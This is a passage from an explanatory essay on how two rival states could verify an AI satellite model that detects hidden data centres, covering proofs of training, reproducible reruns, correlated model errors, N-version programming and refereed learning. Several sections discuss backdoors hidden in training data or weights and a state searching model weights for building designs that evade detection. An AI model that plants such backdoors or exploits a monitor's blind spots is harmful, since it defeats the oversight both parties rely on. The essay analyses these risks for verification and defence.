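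In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which checks a model for traces of its training data. Arun and colleagues explain that the trainer again hands over checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether each one has partly memorized the data it was just trained on. This is much faster than repeating the training, so the verifier can test every segment. Baker and colleagues recommend such tests for catching a trainer who joins segments from different runs and presents them as a single run. Rerunning a random sample of segments could easily miss the few false joins. But a model that has memorized the declared data may also have been trained on a small amount of undeclared data, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

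*SciCheck* (2026) keeps the tolerance but fixes the older method's main weaknesses. After every epoch, or pass through the data, the trainer commits before the verifier draws a random sample, as with a data centre's records. The draw can use the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which nobody knows in advance. The verifier also divides the error by how far the weights moved in the segment. In the straight-line example, the error and the claimed movement are both 0.9, so the relative error is 100%. The trainer can delete the segments that weren't chosen, so it never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the chosen segments.

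The tolerance still leaves room for small changes, which an exact comparison with RepOps, a rounding log or an emulator would rule out.

### Proving the training instead

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the verifier wouldn't have to see the data or rerun anything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs.

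Proving training takes much more computation than proving inference, because training has many steps and each includes a backward pass and an update. According to *zkLLMPoT*, a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model tiny by current standards. At that rate, a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take 2.3 years to prove, and Open-1B's steps are far larger.

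Fine-tuning is more practical to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step, depending on the number of added weights, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps. A laptop checked the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds. But such a proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in the original model.

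*zkLLMPoT* proves only a finished model's score, so the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the score is no evidence of where the weights came from.

### Weights as compiled software

Software developers use a similar method called a reproducible build. They publish a program's source code, and anyone can compile it and check that the result is identical to the program they distribute. If an attacker has tampered with the distributed file, the two won't match. In AI training, the code, data and seeds correspond to the source, and the weights correspond to the finished program.

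The comparison works well for tampering, but a reproducible build is useful mainly because people can read the source. A reviewer who finds a secret password in the source knows what the finished program will do with it. The training code is also short enough to read, but the data isn't. Open-1B is a small model, yet reading its training data at five tokens per second without a break would take about 2,500 years. Even then, a reader couldn't work out the weights' behaviour from the documents, because each document changes many weights slightly, and its effect depends on all the other documents.

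An audit makes the auditor certain which data went into the training, so once somebody suspects a problem, they can search that data for its cause. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases. They also claim that it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present, but knowing the data isn't enough for that.

If the company changed the weights after the agreed training, or secretly added photographs to the data, China's full rerun will produce different weights. But if the agreed data already contains photographs of the building in Nevada labelled "warehouse", China will train a model with the same blind spot. A rerun will also reproduce the effects of a flawed objective. For instance, a training program that counts every missed site equally may produce a model that finds the many ordinary data centres but misses a rare, disguised kind. The model may also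 have unintentionally learned to recognize data centres by the car parks next to them, and an exact rerun will reproduce that too.

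## What a matching rerun shows about a model no one understands

Even if both states have repeated the training of the satellite model, they can't tell from the weights why it flags one building and not another. It is an opaque model: anyone can read and run the weights, but no one can fully explain the outputs. The states may still be tempted to trust its verdicts because their runs agree. The argument goes like this:

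1. Both states ran the agreed model on the same image.
2. Their outputs match to the last bit.
3. Therefore, neither state tampered with the run.
4. Therefore, both can trust the verdict that the image shows no data centre.

The conclusion about tampering is sound, as long as the digests cover all the logits, neither state could copy the other's result, and their chips don't share a flaw. The conclusion about the verdict doesn't follow. A match shows what the model computes from a certain file, while the verdict is a claim about a piece of land in Nevada. To get from one to the other, the states need four more premises:

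- The image is authentic.
- The model can handle this kind of site.
- The model is equally reliable on both states' territory.
- The model has no hidden behaviour, such as ignoring one particular building.

A rerun tests none of these, because honest runs match whether the premises are true or false.

### Faithful runs with wrong verdicts

Suppose two companies check an invoice on the same type of calculator, which has a design fault that makes it give 54 for 7 × 8. If both get 54, the match is good evidence that they pressed the same keys and that neither rigged its calculator. Anyone can expose the fault by adding up eight sevens, because arithmetic defines the right answer. An AI model that identifies data centres in overhead images is harder to check, since no formula defines what a data centre looks like from above. To find out whether the model is right about a building, somebody has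 to learn what is inside.

A model can also fail on a kind of site that its training data didn't include. Suppose every data centre in the training images has chillers on the roof or cooling towers next to it. A state then moves its chips into an old paper mill and cools them with river water. The model gives the mill the same low score whichever state runs it.

The states might not discover this problem through testing, because the model could get 99% of 1,000 test images right when none of the images showed a converted factory. Even if the test included 20 converted factories and the model found them all, it might still miss up to 14% of such sites (at 95% confidence). To narrow this range, the states would need images of more converted factories, since repeating the test on the same images wouldn't help.

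The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image* relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Yandex had covered a Russian missile site near St. Petersburg with copied forest on its satellite image. Two states that ran the same model on an image doctored this way would get identical outputs, and the model would correctly detect only trees.

The missile site remained visible on Western satellite maps. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) recommends comparing independent sources in this way and gives another example from Seoul, where the South Korean service Naver shows copied forest over a military area, Google Earth blurs it, and an archive from the mapping company Esri shows buildings and roads. Purchased images can be falsified too. In 2013, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen reported that an aerial photograph he had bought of a Dutch air base showed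 trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area.

Yandex's editors left visible seams and repeated patches of trees, but Strick warns that an edit made with generative AI could be harder to spot. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes how a state-aligned Iranian newspaper posted an AI-altered picture of an American base, which received millions of views. One clue was a row of cars parked in the same positions as in the original photograph. The two states should therefore each photograph every site with their own satellites and run the model on both images.

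### Uneven errors and hidden behaviour

Two states can apply the same model to both territories and still get an unfair result. Suppose the training data contained more American data centres than Chinese ones, and the model finds 95% of hidden American sites but only 80% of hidden Chinese ones. If each state hides 20 sites, the model misses one in the United States and four in China. The overall detection rate of 87.5% does not show this difference, so the states should measure the error rate for each territory separately.

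Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. Repeating the training with a jointly drawn seed removes some opportunities to plant it, but the agreed data may still contain misleading examples. Testing the finished model can't rule it out either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can hold hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find.

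### Independent programs that fail together

Engineers have used a similar argument from agreement for safety-critical software. Some proposed writing two versions of a program, running both on many inputs, and accepting any outputs that matched. This saves the work of finding the right answers by other means, but it is safe only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption in the 1986 experiment mentioned earlier.

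The 27 programmers were students at two universities who did not discuss the task with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and to pass 200 tests before the main run of a million tests. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already run on several million test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

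Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the faults behind the shared failures seemed unrelated, and that some were in completely different parts of the programs.

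Critics blamed the results on poor programming methods. Knight and Leveson reply that a later study led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, reached the same conclusion. They also stress that their finding applies only to the problem they tested, and that they never claimed that using several versions is useless. On average, a majority vote among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of the inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%.

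Two runs of one AI model are even less diverse than these programs, because both use the same weights and go wrong on exactly the same images. Suppose a model judges 90% of difficult images correctly. The table below shows how much a second opinion adds when it agrees with the first, assuming the answers are "yes" or "no" and any second model is also right 90% of the time.

| Source of the second opinion | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are right |
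|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A different model with partly shared errors | 86% | 6% | 93.5% |
| A different model with independent errors | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |

Rerunning the same model leaves the states exactly as uncertain about the building as they were before.

### What the states gain from a fixed model

The states still have good reasons to use a model that both can rerun. Once they have committed to its weights, neither can swap it for another unnoticed. If they used a panel of human analysts instead, a government could replace or pressure an analyst, and nobody could check whether the same analyst would have judged the image differently a month earlier.

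Either state can also rerun the model on an altered image. Suppose the model gives a building a score of 0.9, and one state suspects the car park next to it is the reason. It replaces the car park with grass, runs the model again and gets 0.3. Its rival can reproduce both scores, so they don't have to argue about whether the effect is real. They could also look for uneven treatment by pasting the same building into landscapes from both countries. However, an edited image may contain odd details that affect the score, and the states can test only the features they think of.

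The states can also keep a shared record of the model's errors. Whenever they learn what a building contains, for example from an inspection or a leak, they add the image, the model's score and the building's actual contents. While the weights stay the same, every entry remains valid evidence about the model in use. If the states replace the model, they can run the new one on all the old images.

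The record will contain many false alarms but few misses, because inspectors will mostly visit buildings that the model has flagged. To find misses, they also have to visit unflagged buildings. If ten of 10,000 unflagged buildings are data centres, 100 random visits have about a 10% chance of finding one. Testing the model on declared data centres is easier, since the states already know what they are, but the model may do much better on them than on secret sites because nobody has tried to hide them.

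### The cost of open access

Open access also lets each state search privately for buildings that the model misclassifies. A state planning a secret data centre can create images of possible designs, varying the roof, cooling equipment and surroundings, and run the model on each.

This search doesn't take much computing. By the earlier estimate, the model uses 2 × 10^14 operations per image. A GPU running at 10^14 operations per second, well below the top speed of a current chip, would take two seconds per image. A hundred such GPUs could test 4.3 million designs a day. If the model failed to detect one design in 100,000, the state would find about 43 such designs a day. With access to the weights, it could also calculate which changes lower the score fastest. It then builds one of the undetected designs. When both states rerun the model, they get the same result, that the building isn't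 a data centre.

The rival can run the same kind of search and propose corrections, but a state that finds a blind spot may gain more by exploiting it than by reporting it. Keeping the weights fixed makes this worse, because a disguise that works once will keep working as long as the states use the model. The states could prevent private searches by locking the weights in a jointly guarded facility, but then neither could rerun the model at home.

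### Using several models

If the states use several independently trained models, a disguise has to fool all of them. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. The best measurements of this come from language models answering multiple-choice questions, so they are only a rough guide to models that analyze satellite images.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. If two states each pick the best model they can find, the two models may share many of their errors.

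Some pairs of models make the same mistakes far more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs on difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% for one pair to 46.5% for another. The states should therefore measure this overlap on images with known answers before they choose their models.

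The parties can't rely on the models' confidence to expose shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two developers on 46 science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when models from both developers chose the same wrong answer, they were usually confident in it. The sample is small, and flaws in the questions may explain part of the overlap.

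*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

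An ambiguous definition could cause shared errors in the satellite case too. If the labelling rules don't specify whether a half-finished data centre counts, different models trained on the same labels may all learn to ignore construction sites. The states should therefore agree on a precise definition, and then each should collect and label its own training images.

A majority vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That figure includes some luck, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random will usually pick the right option.

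When looking for hidden data centres, the states can examine every building that any model flags, not just those flagged by a majority. Knight and Leveson describe a similarly cautious rule on the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs controlled the signals and a disagreement turned them red. This rule causes more false alarms. If each of three models wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 images, the states have to examine up to 300 harmless buildings, compared with 100 for one model. The rule also doesn't help find a building that every model misses.

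### Late disclosure and human review

Whoever trains the model knows its weights and could design a building to fool it. To prevent this, the states could also wait to train the model until the satellites have taken their pictures. They would agree on the data and the program in advance, and draw the training seed together only after the pictures exist. Each would then train the model at home, which would take about a month on 48 GPUs for a model like Open-1B.

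Both states know the weights afterwards, so they need a new model for each round. But a new seed may leave many of the old blind spots in place, so a state could train 20 models on the agreed data with different seeds and look for a design that fools them all. To make this harder, each state could hold back part of the training data until the pictures exist, but its rival would then have no time to check that data for misleading examples.

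Human analysts can use evidence that the model isn't given, such as a new power line to a supposed warehouse. At two minutes per image, one analyst could review 10,000 images in about eight weeks, so for a list that short the states don't have to depend on the model alone. Reviewing 10 million buildings would take one analyst about 185 working years, so analysts could review only the flagged images and a random sample of the rest. They might also disagree in ways that suit their governments, and rerunning the model can't settle that.

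Using another AI model as the reviewer would bring back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one.

### A referee for accuracy

Refereed delegation settles which of two parties ran a program correctly. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) use the same idea to decide which of two models is more accurate. They point out that existing methods for checking a computation seem poorly suited to this question, even if the verifier has the model's code.

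They assume that finding the truth about an input is possible but expensive, as when it takes a laboratory experiment. Two provers do most of the work for a weak verifier, and at least one of them is honest. In the satellite case, the United States could back model A and China model B, with an inspector as the verifier. A simple version would go as follows:

1. The inspector draws images at random from an agreed collection.
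2. Both states report each model's answer for every image, and what the building really contains wherever the models disagree.
3. If the two reports differ, the inspector picks one disputed fact and checks it.
4. The inspector rejects the report that was wrong on this fact and uses the other to choose the model with fewer errors.

The inspector has to visit at most one building, but the provers need to know the truth about more of them. The protocol can guarantee, with high probability, that the chosen model's error rate is at most

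(1 + ε) × the better model's error rate + η

The two allowances, ε and η, determine the amount of work. Up to constant factors, the inspector draws (1 + 1/ε²)/η images, and the provers need the truth about 1 + 1/ε² of them. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that is 10,100 images, of which the provers need the truth about 101.

An allowance of one percentage point is too large for something as rare as a hidden data centre. If 40 of 10,000 images show one, a model that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.4%. Canetti and colleagues also have a protocol without η, which samples only from inputs on which the two models disagree. In general, the provers' work in this protocol grows exponentially with the size of the input, because they may have to run both models on every possible input. The states could avoid this by comparing the models only on the 10,000 images they already have, but the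 result might not apply to later images.

Refereed learning therefore extends checking from execution to accuracy, but only if the honest prover can learn the truth. Each state knows what its own buildings contain but may know little about its rival's. If the US falsely reports that a building in Nevada is a warehouse, an honest China may have no evidence to the contrary. In that case the reports don't differ, and the inspector never visits. To prevent this, the states would need independent evidence about every sampled building on which the models disagree, which could mean about a hundred inspections instead of one.

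The inspector must also be free to choose which building to check. Canetti and colleagues prove that a verifier given only randomly chosen examples with known answers needs at least about 1/η of them, where η is the allowance. If the allowance is one image in 10,000, the inspector would need at least about 10,000 buildings.

The protocol also only ranks two models, and images they agree on don't affect the ranking. If both models miss the data centre in the paper mill, the inspector will have no reason to go there.
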